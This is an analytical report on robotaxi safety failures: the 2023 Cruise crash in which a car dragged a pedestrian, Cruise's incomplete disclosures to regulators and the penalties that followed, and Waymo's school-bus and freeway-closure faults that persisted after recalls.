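| +3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's motion | moving |
| by +5 | Remote staff connect to the car | moving |
| +5.8 | The software enters a degraded mode and begins to stop the car | slowing |
| +8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

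Less than 17 seconds passed between her first step into the road and the car's final stop.

### Errors before the impact

The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing because it correctly predicted that she would clear its lane in time. Koopman reads California's crosswalk rule as applying regardless of what the signals show, but the rule also allows a driver to take "any other action" that keeps the pedestrian safe, so it is arguable whether the car broke the rule.

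The extra speed mattered more than the legal point. If the car had held 13.5 miles an hour once she had left its lane, she would have landed roughly 40 feet ahead of it instead of 21.5, going by the speeds in Exponent's analysis. Braking from 13.5 miles an hour also takes little more than half the distance needed at the car's actual speed, so the car could have stopped short of her even with the same slow reaction. But few drivers would hold back for a pedestrian who has already passed unless they noticed that she was stuck in the next lane.

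About 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, its software forecast paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. But the software compared each path only with the Cruise car's own, and Exponent found that it "did not consider the potential of a collision" between the woman and the Nissan. Neither forecast path entered the Cruise car's lane, so the car did not slow down. Koopman accepts that a design team might find it impractical to predict where a pedestrian will land after another car hits her, but he considers that uncertainty a reason to slow down beside a likely collision.

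The Nissan carried the woman for about 1.7 seconds, first on its bonnet and then on its roof. Within a second of the Nissan hitting her, the Cruise software was classifying and tracking her only intermittently, presumably because a person tumbling over a car neither looks nor moves like a pedestrian. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The car braked because a cruder check detected "occupied space" ahead and treated it as a possible person. Koopman lists this sensible fallback among the things that went right, but it came late. The software sent the command to brake about half a second after she landed, and the car slowed by only half a mile an hour before it hit her.

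### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over, depending on what the car had hit, which side of the car had made contact and how severe the collision seemed. A frontal collision with a person should have produced an emergency stop. A side collision triggered an "outermost lane stop", in which the car kept driving to the edge of the road.

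The software used its tracking data from just before the impact to decide which side of the car had made contact. At that range, the only part of the woman in the lidar's view was one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, and the software concluded that she had been beside the car. It therefore recorded a side impact, although the car had run her over.

Koopman writes that the car "essentially forgot" it had hit a pedestrian. According to Exponent's narrower account, the software had the wrong position for her. Its failure to classify her made no difference to what it did next, because after a collision it treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person. If Exponent is right, better tracking or a more cautious rule about moving would have prevented the dragging, but better recognition of people alone would not have.

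Even after that mistake, the car did not need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not classify the car's position as an acceptable place to stop. Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed where it was. Koopman replies that maps will always contain errors and that a car has to be safe despite them.

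The car requested remote assistance, but its software was not designed to wait for a reply before moving. The only reason Quinn Emanuel's report gives for this is the aim of reaching a minimal risk condition. Koopman suspects that Cruise was responding to criticism of cars that blocked traffic, which would mean that an attempt to fix that problem contributed to a much worse injury.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the crash. The components worked as Cruise had designed them, but the design was inadequate. Koopman classifies this as a functional insufficiency, the term NHTSA's administrator applied in 2026 to robotaxis at emergency scenes.

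### Why it stopped after 20 feet

Cruise had programmed its cars to travel up to 100 feet or one full block while looking for a place to pull over. This car stopped after about 20 feet because the woman's body was resisting its motion. At 3.8 seconds a wheel slipped and the traction control came on. By then one wheel (the left rear in Exponent's text, the left front in Koopman's timeline) was turning at a different speed from the others. At 5.8 seconds the difference had grown large enough for the software to put the car into a degraded state.

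Cruise's software handled malfunctions by putting the car into one of five degraded states, ranked by how much driving ability it had left. The more serious states made the car stop. This safeguard worked, but it responded to an apparent fault in the car. The software never recognised that someone was under the car, although the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout. It briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. If her body had resisted the wheels less, they might have kept turning at the same speed, and the car might have driven several times as far.

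The remote staff had very little time to cut the dragging short. *In a single night* (Mathews, 2024) reports that the car sent a three-second video to the control room in Scottsdale, Arizona, but had begun to pull over by the time the video reached the agents' screens. Staff also had a live connection within five seconds of the impact, which left them a little under four seconds to understand the scene and stop the car before it came to rest. One operator later recalled seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing the bumps, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over.

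Cruise's remote staff were more useful once the car had stopped with its left rear tyre on the woman's legs. Emergency crews spoke to them over the car's voice link and asked them to keep it still. But Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise had called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash.

The woman arrived at a hospital in critical condition and was later discharged, and Cruise settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million, Mathews reported. No public account distinguishes the injuries caused by the two collisions from those caused by the dragging. Koopman has no doubt that the dragging made her injuries much worse.

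### Cruise's defence and Koopman's reply

Cruise argued that a human driver had caused the crash and that the sequence of events was extremely rare. In a January 2024 statement, the company wrote that a hit-and-run driver had launched the pedestrian into the path of its car, "which unavoidably struck her".

The crash began with the Nissan's driver, whom San Francisco police found "most at fault", though they also cited the pedestrian for a violation. Whether the Cruise car could have avoided the pedestrian depends on whether it is compared with a human driver or with what a computer could have done.

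Exponent assumed that a human driver would take 2 to 3 seconds to react, which is typical for an unexpected hazard at night, and just over a second to brake. Together these exceed the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. The sum slightly overstates the difficulty, because a braking car takes longer to reach her than one that keeps its speed. Exponent calculated that braking had to begin at least 0.78 seconds before impact to stop in time, which left a driver 2.1 seconds to react after the Nissan struck her. A quick driver who saw the Nissan hit her and understood what had happened might just have managed this, but most would not have.

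A computer should not need two seconds to react. Exponent nevertheless wrote that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. This is hard to reconcile with the same calculation, since the software took only about half a second to react once she was in its lane. Had it reacted as quickly to the first collision and braked hard, it would have had well over a second to spare. The redacted passages may contain a reason for Exponent's caution. If the software reacted only to her landing in the lane, it would have needed to brake with no delay, which no real system can do. "Unavoidably" is therefore a fair description of the last second before the car hit her, but it is too generous about the few seconds before that.

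Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. The industry promotes robotaxis as having better sensors and faster reactions than people, but Cruise's experts excused this robotaxi partly because a person could not have reacted in time. Cruise's early description of the braking also looks too favourable. Axios' *Driverless cars may need to drive more like humans* (2023) quoted Cruise as saying the car "braked aggressively to minimize the impact", but the hard braking came almost entirely after the impact.

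The evidence on the dragging firmly supports Koopman. The Nissan's driver had no part in the Cruise car's decision to move again. Exponent, working for Cruise, conceded that an alert human driver would have known of the impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

The claim that such crashes are rare has better support, but it doesn't excuse the design. The day after the crash, engineering and safety staff asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until it had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify it, given the cars' overall record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) later estimated that, because of this defect, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

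That would be negligible for one person driving 10,000 miles a year. A fleet that drove a million miles a week would have such a collision once every ten weeks to two years. Koopman notes more generally that road deaths are rare enough to count per 100 million miles, so serious harm on the road consists largely of infrequent events. He also considers it quite foreseeable that a car will knock a pedestrian into another lane. The exact sequence, with a raised leg and a faulty map, was probably not foreseeable, but Cruise didn't need to foresee it to adopt a rule that a car which may have hit a person stays where it is.

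### Whether a safety monitor would have prevented the dragging

Koopman thinks a safety monitor in the car would probably have prevented the dragging entirely by shutting off the automated driving and then calling for help. The timings support this. The car stood still for only a twentieth of a second, too short a time for anyone to react, but a monitor would have had earlier warning. The Nissan struck the woman in the next lane 4.7 seconds before the Cruise car moved off again, and the Cruise car itself hit her 1.83 seconds before it did so. Exponent's range for reacting to an expected hazard is 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, so a monitor who went for the brake on feeling the impact would have had a foot on the pedal before the car set off. A monitor who took 3 seconds would still have greatly shortened the dragging.

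Koopman also suggests that a monitor might have prevented the first impact by slowing down when the woman got stuck in traffic. That is less certain, because a monitor has the same limits as any other driver and would have had to act on the developing danger before the Nissan hit her, or very soon afterwards. Both arguments depend on the monitor paying attention, which is hard to do for hours while the car drives well by itself.

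A monitor in every car would also remove much of the commercial reason for a robotaxi. A cheaper way to prevent the dragging, which Koopman also recommends, is to make the car wait for remote staff before it moves again after a collision that may involve a person. In this crash, remote staff were connected within five seconds, so the wait might have been short.

Making cars wait for remote staff after a possible collision with a pedestrian would add little to the staff's work, even with many false alarms for each real collision. These collisions are far less common than the dark traffic signals that overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff in the 2025 power cut. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counted only five collisions with pedestrians in records that Cruise supplied to federal investigators. A waiting car may block a lane, but that is a minor harm compared with moving before anyone has checked under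 it.

### The recall of 950 cars

Cruise submitted a recall to NHTSA on 2 November 2023, a month after the crash. The official version, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), is dated 7 November. It covers the driverless software in 950 cars, all of which had the defect, and includes versions dating back to October 2021. The fault may therefore have been in service for up to two years before it injured someone.

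Cruise said it had needed about three weeks to search its driving data and run simulations because the circumstances were so unusual. In the meantime, its driverless cars stayed on the road with the same software. They stopped in California when the DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and elsewhere when Cruise paused the rest of its driverless fleet two days later, so none were in service by the time of the recall. Cruise had already updated the test cars that still ran with human supervision, and it promised to update the others before they returned to the road.

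The update changed the collision detection subsystem, which detects a collision and selects what the car does afterwards. According to Cruise, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October with the new version. In the filing, Cruise did not explain how, or say whether cars now had to wait for remote staff after hitting someone. It also did not mention any change to how fast a car approaches a person in a crosswalk, whether it anticipates a collision in the next lane, or how soon it brakes for someone on the ground. Based on this description, an updated car would presumably still have hit the woman at 18.6 miles an hour, but would then have stayed where it was.

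On 16 October 2023 NHTSA opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians in the road. It had two crash reports, including the one for 2 October, and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Cruise's records contained 1,113 reports of a conflict with a pedestrian. Three of the five collisions caused an injury, which appears to conflict with Quinn Emanuel's statement that the October crash was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. The two counts may cover different cars or different degrees of injury.

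NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025, noting that the car had taken some avoiding action in all five collisions, that the recall dealt with behaviour after a crash, and that Cruise had since stopped operating. It made no finding on whether a car should speed up while someone is walking across its lane.

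## What Cruise told regulators, and how it lost its permits

Cruise's contractors saw signs of the dragging on the night of the crash, but the DMV did not receive a full video until 13 October. Most of the public evidence about the days in between comes from a review that the law firm Quinn Emanuel carried out for Cruise. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents, including emails, texts and Slack messages.

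The messages are the best part of this evidence, because people wrote most of them before they knew that anyone would investigate. The firm's conclusions need more caution, because its clients were Cruise and General Motors and its lawyers interviewed no regulators. Four contractors who had been at the scene declined to talk or did not reply, some of them after Cruise had laid them off. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith also points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the lawyers quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'.

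Cruise hired the firm the day after it lost its permits, when it was already in dispute with the DMV. In messages from the review, transcribed by the software engineer Dan Luu, Cruise's chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, warned that nobody would trust the word of Cruise employees and proposed bringing in outsiders. The head of government affairs agreed and hoped to prove that the DMV had made a false statement. The review's findings were harsh on Cruise's managers but largely favoured the company on the two points most important to its defence: which video it played and whether it meant to deceive.

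### What Cruise knew by the morning

Cruise's support contractors began arriving at the junction within 15 minutes of the crash. One took more than 100 photographs and videos, and saw blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. Someone told him to bring his phone in instead of posting the pictures to the usual Slack channel, and he thought this was to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m.

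The car's 45-second recording, with nine camera views, showed the dragging and was ready at 2:14 a.m. Cruise's software sent an alert only after processing the rest of the car's data, so staff didn't receive a link to the recording until 6:28. In the meantime, more than 200 people passed through an online "war room" meant to establish what had happened. They focused mostly on the press, because early news stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Cruise was right to object to those stories, but it set its priorities for the next day around that objection.

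At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, wrote in the war room's Slack channel, which had 77 people in it, that he had noticed from the remote-assistance data that the car had driven on for another one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under it at the time, and Wood replied, "I believe so". More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where the dragging was discussed, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45.

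During the first meeting, the chief operating officer, Gil West, told the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and other leaders the news. According to Luu's transcript, Vogt responded by suggesting a simulation of how a Cruise car would have behaved in the Nissan's place, which he said "might be quite powerful". Three weeks later Cruise published the result, in which the simulated car avoided the pedestrian.

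The leaders decided not to correct what the company had told the press. Well into the afternoon, communications staff were still telling reporters that the car had stopped completely immediately after the impact, and showing them a video that ended at that point. One employee described the leadership as "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner". The head of communications argued that the company was not obliged to share anything with the press. Smith replies that it had already shared something, and this evidence supports his conclusion that at some point Cruise began to mislead the public intentionally.

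At a 12:40 p.m. meeting, Vogt and West turned down the staff's proposal to ground the fleet, and that evening they disbanded the war room. Koopman thinks grounding it would have given Cruise more credibility with regulators. It would also have removed the immediate danger while officials worked out what had happened.

### Five briefings on 3 October

Cruise began contacting officials about three hours after the crash. In the meetings that followed, its staff planned to describe the crash briefly, play the full video and answer questions. Several called this letting the video "speak for itself". Wood played the video from his home computer, which had a poor internet connection for much of the day.

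| Time | Officials | The video | The dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | Mayor's transport adviser | Played twice, with connection faults | Not discussed |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Froze and blacked out; Wood paused it after the impact and did not resume | Not discussed |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and California Highway Patrol | Disputed | Not discussed |
| 12:30 p.m. | CPUC, by telephone | Not shown; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered it | Not discussed |
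| 3:30 p.m. | San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | Played without faults, as many as six times | Officials noticed it and asked |

Before the NHTSA meeting, the deputy general counsel had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and Wood had an answer ready. The NHTSA officials did not ask about the movement because they had not seen it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. Afterwards someone marked the prepared answer "[Not discussed]".

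In an exchange that made matters worse, either Wood or an NHTSA official remarked that the last thing anyone would want to do was move the car with a pedestrian underneath, and the other agreed. Quinn Emanuel thinks the remark was about keeping the car still during the rescue, but officials who had not seen the end of the video could easily have concluded that the car had never moved.

The method did work in Wood's last presentation, where the video played properly and an official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. Two of the four Cruise staff at the meeting had not known about the dragging either, and one compared seeing it to a "jolt of lightning". The next day, Aaron Peskin, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, told a Forbes reporter about it. Forbes published the story on 6 October, apparently the first public report of the dragging. Cruise had declined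 to comment, to avoid another round of news coverage.

Cruise's representative and the CPUC's Ashlyn Kong give conflicting accounts of their call that day. Kong (2023), in *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause*, swore that he told her the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance, and that he did not offer her a video. He says he offered one and she declined. A Cruise message from 10 October, before the dispute began, supports him, though its writer was not on the call. By both accounts, he did not mention the dragging.

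### What the DMV saw

The California DMV wrote in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the footage it saw on 3 October ended with the car's first stop. According to the order, Cruise did not disclose that the car then moved again, and the department learned of this only from another government agency.

Most of the Cruise staff who attended and could remember told Quinn Emanuel that Wood had played the full video, though one agreed with the DMV that he had not. Some thought officials had been too shocked to watch the end. Cruise's security analysts found that Wood had the full video on his computer and had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but they could not tell which file he had played. Wood said his media player's history listed only the full video. Just after the meeting, he apologised to a colleague for "the bandwidth issues".

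A DMV official's complaint on 13 October does not establish that Cruise had already shown the department the full video. That day Cruise showed the department a new nine-minute video from six cameras, without the low frontal views that most clearly showed the car moving off. The official objected that this was not the video they had seen before and asked for the nine-camera view. That could have meant the full video, which had nine views, but according to Luu's notes so did two clips of 12 and 14 seconds that did not include the dragging. Cruise's agenda for the 3 October meeting linked to the 12-second clip.

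The 12-second clip does not match the DMV's description because it ended before the Cruise car hit the woman, and DMV officials remembered seeing the car brake to a halt. A full video that froze would match, as would one that Wood paused where he had paused it for NHTSA an hour earlier. In either case, both sides could be telling the truth, because Wood could have opened the full video without the officials seeing the end of it. The DMV's recollection also predates the later argument. On 11 October, five days before DMV staff directly accused Cruise of misleading them, Kong heard them say they wanted a longer version than the one Cruise had shared.

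Quinn Emanuel considers the dispute over the video "beside the point", since nobody from Cruise told the DMV in words that the car had dragged someone. At most, as two Cruise employees recalled, Wood said that the car had gone to a "minimal risk condition". To anyone who had not seen the footage, this would have suggested a car parked safely at the kerb. Bleich, Cruise's chief lawyer, who sat in the same room as the DMV's director, said that he too left the meeting unaware of the dragging.

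### The written reports to NHTSA

Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports, which a bad connection cannot explain. NHTSA asks on its form for a description of the "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and the deputy general counsel and the communications director approved it. During editing, "launching the pedestrian" became "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding that the car had moved again. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October.

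For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for updates, "in particular" on the pedestrian. One replied that he had no news, meaning about her medical condition, but the paralegal thought he meant there was no news at all. The report, filed on 11 October, therefore stated that there were no updates. No lawyer appears to have read it before Cruise filed it. Cruise did not add the dragging to its crash reports until 3 November, a day after describing it in the recall filing. General Motors had pressed for the change, while one of Cruise's lawyers had thought the recall filing would be enough.

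Some Cruise staff argued that the reports were only meant to notify NHTSA that a crash had happened, but the wording of the form contradicts this. Their better argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m., almost an hour before it filed the first report. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which later settled the matter, confirms that the video came first. The agency could have discovered the dragging that afternoon, but its formal crash record did not include it for a month.

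### The order of 24 October

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It left a third permit in place, so Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The DMV gave two separate grounds for suspending the deployment permit.

The first ground is unsafe performance. California's rules allow a suspension when the DMV determines that a company's vehicles are "not safe for the public's operation". The DMV reasoned that because the car had tried to pull over with a person underneath it, Cruise's vehicles "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" when a crash involves a pedestrian. This ground depends only on what the car did, so it would have applied even if Cruise had explained everything on the first morning.

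The second is misrepresentation, since a company can lose its permit if it has "misrepresented any information related to safety" of its technology. The department did not identify a false statement. It relied on Cruise's failure to disclose the pullover, which it said made it harder to evaluate the cars in time. Cruise could have argued that an omission is not a misrepresentation when the full video was on the screen. It had five days to request a hearing, but the suspension would have stayed in force in the meantime.

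The California DMV (2023) was more careful in its separate order on the testing permit. It treated the same silence as an "act or omission" that created an unreasonable risk to the public, so it did not have to show that Cruise had misrepresented anything.

On the day of the order, Cruise finally described the dragging in a blog post. It also wrote that it had "proactively shared information" with all three agencies, "including the full video". Kong pointed out that this was untrue for the CPUC. The CPUC had requested the video on 5 October, and Cruise supplied it on the 19th, the last day allowed. In the accompanying written answer, Cruise said that the car had pulled over but not that a woman was underneath.

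### Penalties and departures

The CPUC opened its own case in December 2023 over the missing information and the blog post. Cruise offered $75,000 and asked for mediation. A judge refused mediation in January because Cruise was the only party to the case and would "be negotiating against and with itself" (California Public Utilities Commission, 2024). Cruise then raised its offer to $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days of withholding information (Claims Journal, 2024). The commission accepted the modified settlement on 20 June 2024 (California Public Utilities Commission, *CPED Monthly Activity Report June 2024*, 2024).

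The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) also rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024). So the review that Cruise had paid for remained the main account of what its staff had known. Cruise's passenger permit stayed suspended, with no date for its return, according to NBC Bay Area.

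NHTSA's consent order followed on 26 September 2024, with a civil penalty of $1.5 million. By then, Cruise had reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The order required Cruise to report every 90 days, for at least two years, on its fleet, mileage, software updates and known traffic violations. Cruise also had to give NHTSA the benchmarks it used to decide when to expand, and any that would require it to cut back. An outside regulator would want to know a company's threshold for shrinking its fleet, but NHTSA obtained Cruise's only as part of a penalty.

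In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged Cruise with a crime over the first written report. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company admitted providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation of the crash. It agreed to pay $500,000, run a safety compliance programme and report on it annually. In return, prosecutors deferred the case for three years and could revive it if Cruise broke the agreement.

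This admission is difficult to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. The two differ partly because the finding, as Cruise summarised it, applied to the "oral briefings on October 3", whereas the criminal charge concerned a document. The lawyers' main argument also has some merit, since a company that wanted to hide the dragging would be unlikely to have sent the video to NHTSA and shown it to the city on the same day.

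But this evidence mostly counts against a plan made in advance. Shortly after the DMV meeting, the deputy general counsel wrote to a colleague that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved". She meant this as a concern, but others were relieved, and one employee reportedly said "we dodged a bullet". About two hours later, with her approval, Cruise filed a report that left out the movement. By then Cruise's staff knew that officials had missed the most serious fact about the crash, but nobody called the DMV to tell them. Cruise's later admission deserves more weight than its own lawyers' finding because it went against the company's interest. However, no court tested the admission, and companies sometimes settle just to end a case.

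Luu instead suggests that Cruise behaved like an ordinary technology company, and was probably more open than most large ones, but worked in an industry where regulators expect much more. This fits Quinn Emanuel's description of an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. If Luu is right, replacing a few managers might not be enough.

Cruise replaced many of its senior staff. Vogt left, as did the chief product officer and the head of communications. Nine others left in December 2023, including leaders from the legal, government affairs and safety teams, and the company cut 24% of its workforce that month. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, much less than Cruise paid the injured woman.

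### Whether the concealment ended Cruise

Koopman wrote in 2024 that the communication mistake, rather than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations in 2023. The timing supports him. The DMV had the full video on 13 October but did not suspend the permits until 24 October. If the car's behaviour alone had required an immediate suspension, eleven days was a long time to leave the same software on the street. At a meeting on 16 October, officials told Cruise that it had misled them. A highway patrol official said afterwards that they felt "punked". A week after the meeting, a political consultant working for Cruise heard from the governor's office that the DMV was angry and did not believe it had seen the full video. That report is third-hand, but the DMV suspended the permits the next day.

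The department may have delayed only because it needed time to study the video and prepare an order that would survive a challenge. The unsafe-performance ground was also serious enough to justify action by itself. In August, within about a day of a much less serious collision with a fire truck, the DMV had asked Cruise to halve its fleet, so it would probably have imposed some restriction in October even if Cruise had been completely open. Openness might have made the restriction less severe. Cruise could have proposed its own pause on 3 October and returned once it had a fix, which took about a month. Instead, officials who no longer believed what it told them suspended its permits indefinitely.

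The permanent closure also had other causes. On 10 December 2024, fourteen months after the crash, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work and move the technology into driver assistance for ordinary cars. It cited the time and money needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market. These reasons are credible because robotaxis were expensive for everyone. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their driverless-car venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without a comparable scandal.

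The suspension nevertheless made both problems worse. Cruise lost more than a year of driverless service while Waymo kept growing, and Fortune (2024) reported in January that General Motors was already scaling back its ambitions. The concealment probably prolonged what would have been a short interruption, and the delay left General Motors funding a weaker business. Cruise might have survived the delay with a richer or more patient owner.

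## School buses and closed freeways: Waymo faults that outlasted their recalls

Cruise lost its permits partly because officials no longer believed it, but Waymo was not comparably secretive about its two most persistent faults. Its cars passed school buses while children were getting on or off, and they drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo told NHTSA about both faults, worked out a cause for each, updated the affected cars and filed recalls, but its cars kept doing much the same things. No injury from either fault has come to light.

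### Why the cars passed school buses

An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off. Texas law requires drivers approaching the bus to stop and stay stopped while the signals are on. In most of the Waymo violations, the car stopped but then drove on while the signals were still on.

*Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reports that the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV aired a video in September 2025 of a Waymo car illegally passing a stopped school bus. The car, which had no safety monitor, passed students on the bus's right side and then the extended stop arm on its left. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

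The Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars that autumn, and Atlanta's schools reported six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Austin asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the usual pick-up and drop-off times. On 24 November an NHTSA official asked the company whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's recall filing of 10 December mentions no such pause.

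That filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), contains Waymo's explanation of the fault. Waymo's software already had features to keep a car from holding up "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses, and they had not caused this kind of problem before. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a version with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do, and by mid-September much of the fleet was using it. A car with this version would correctly slow or stop for a school bus. But in some cases the software then wrongly classified the car as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the path while the bus's signals were still on.

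The rule was presumably meant for courtesies such as pulling forward to let a city bus out, but the new prediction method made it apply where it should not have.

Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to five miles an hour for a bus and then kept going. (TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* gives the same date for the Atlanta incident, so this is probably the car in the video.) In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October an internal safety committee decided to release a fix before the next scheduled update, and Waymo installed it in batches between 5 and 17 November. The new software gives staying stopped for a school bus priority over getting out of another vehicle's way.

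Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The recall covered 3,067 cars, all of which had already been updated. Waymo knew of no collisions linked to the fault, but it knew of 12 citations, the last from 14 November.

Up to this point the process had worked fairly well. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last car's update, and the whole fleet had been updated before NHTSA formally requested records on 3 December in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). According to TTNews, the Austin school district complained that five of the violations came after Waymo had given it an assurance on 5 November. But some cars did not receive the new software until 17 November, so those violations are weaker evidence against the update than they seem.

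### After the update

Better evidence comes from an incident the following January, described in detail in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes safety recommendations. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, a five-lane road in Austin with no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The first vehicle to stop for it was an empty Waymo car coming the other way.

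Three human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo car stayed where it was and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth driver went past, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with its stop arms still extended. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

The recall could not have prevented this, because it dealt with a different cause. In the autumn, the software had correctly decided to stop, then reversed that decision. In January, it referred an uncertain case to a remote assistant, who gave the wrong answer. The answer did come in time, unlike those from remote staff during the San Francisco power cut, which were too slow. Children at the bus stop would have seen no difference between the autumn and January faults. The NTSB has not explained the assistant's mistake. A poor view of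 the far side of the road, a confusing image or haste could each explain it.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, so Waymo can fairly argue that its car behaved no worse than the traffic around it. But Waymo, unlike those drivers, could correct its whole fleet at once, for example by requiring a second opinion before a car passes anything its software flags as a possible school bus. Cars would wait somewhat longer, but a bus rarely stays at a stop for long.

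Another Waymo incident, on 14 January, involved a bus on a route for children with special needs. A week earlier, Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) had put Austin's total at 20 incidents, only one more than in November, though the schools had been on holiday for part of that time.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006), an investigation into whether a recall fixed the problem it was meant to fix, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes NHTSA's filing, in which the agency describes "a large number of reported incidents" and says "a majority" of those it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The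 query replaces the October 2025 inquiry.

NHTSA has not yet found that the recall failed, and the update could have helped a lot even though most incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the update, while the period after it lasted nearly a year, and the fleet grew during that time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Waymo cars passed 40 buses in the two months before the update and 60 in the twelve months after it. Most of the incidents would have come after the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 20 to 5. NHTSA's total is not public, as Bot Mutiny points out, so outsiders can't calculate the real rates and can conclude only that the update did not end the behaviour.

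Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026. If so, this is evidence of improvement, since the period includes the end of one school year and the start of the next. But violations can go uncited, because someone has to notice them, report them and decide to penalise them. Waymo's first known event, on 22 September 2025, drew no citation, and the company found it by monitoring its cars. A more informative figure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses since March in which Waymo's monitoring caught a car moving off too early. Waymo probably has the data to calculate this.

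### Thirteen cars in closed lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Five months later in Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. These were the first such incidents listed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures.

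A month later, on 18 May, the problem appeared in another form in the San Francisco Bay Area, when seven cars drove between the cones marking a closure and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said some of the cars may not have recognised the construction zone, while the software in others gave too much weight to avoiding a different hazard on the freeway and so treated the closed lane as safer. It did not say how many cars each cause applied to.

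At least one car had passengers. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* included video of a Bay Area couple who described speeding through a construction zone with police following. Passengers in that position can ask for a stop, but stopping in a live work zone is also dangerous, and the workers and police outside are best placed to judge whether to stop.

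The most worrying part of these reports is that 12 of the 13 incursions happened on just two days. When one car misreads a layout, others probably will too because they share its software. But the first car's mistake could also be used to warn the rest within minutes. Without the times and places of the individual incursions, it is hard to say whether such a warning could have stopped the fifth car in Phoenix or the seventh in the Bay Area.

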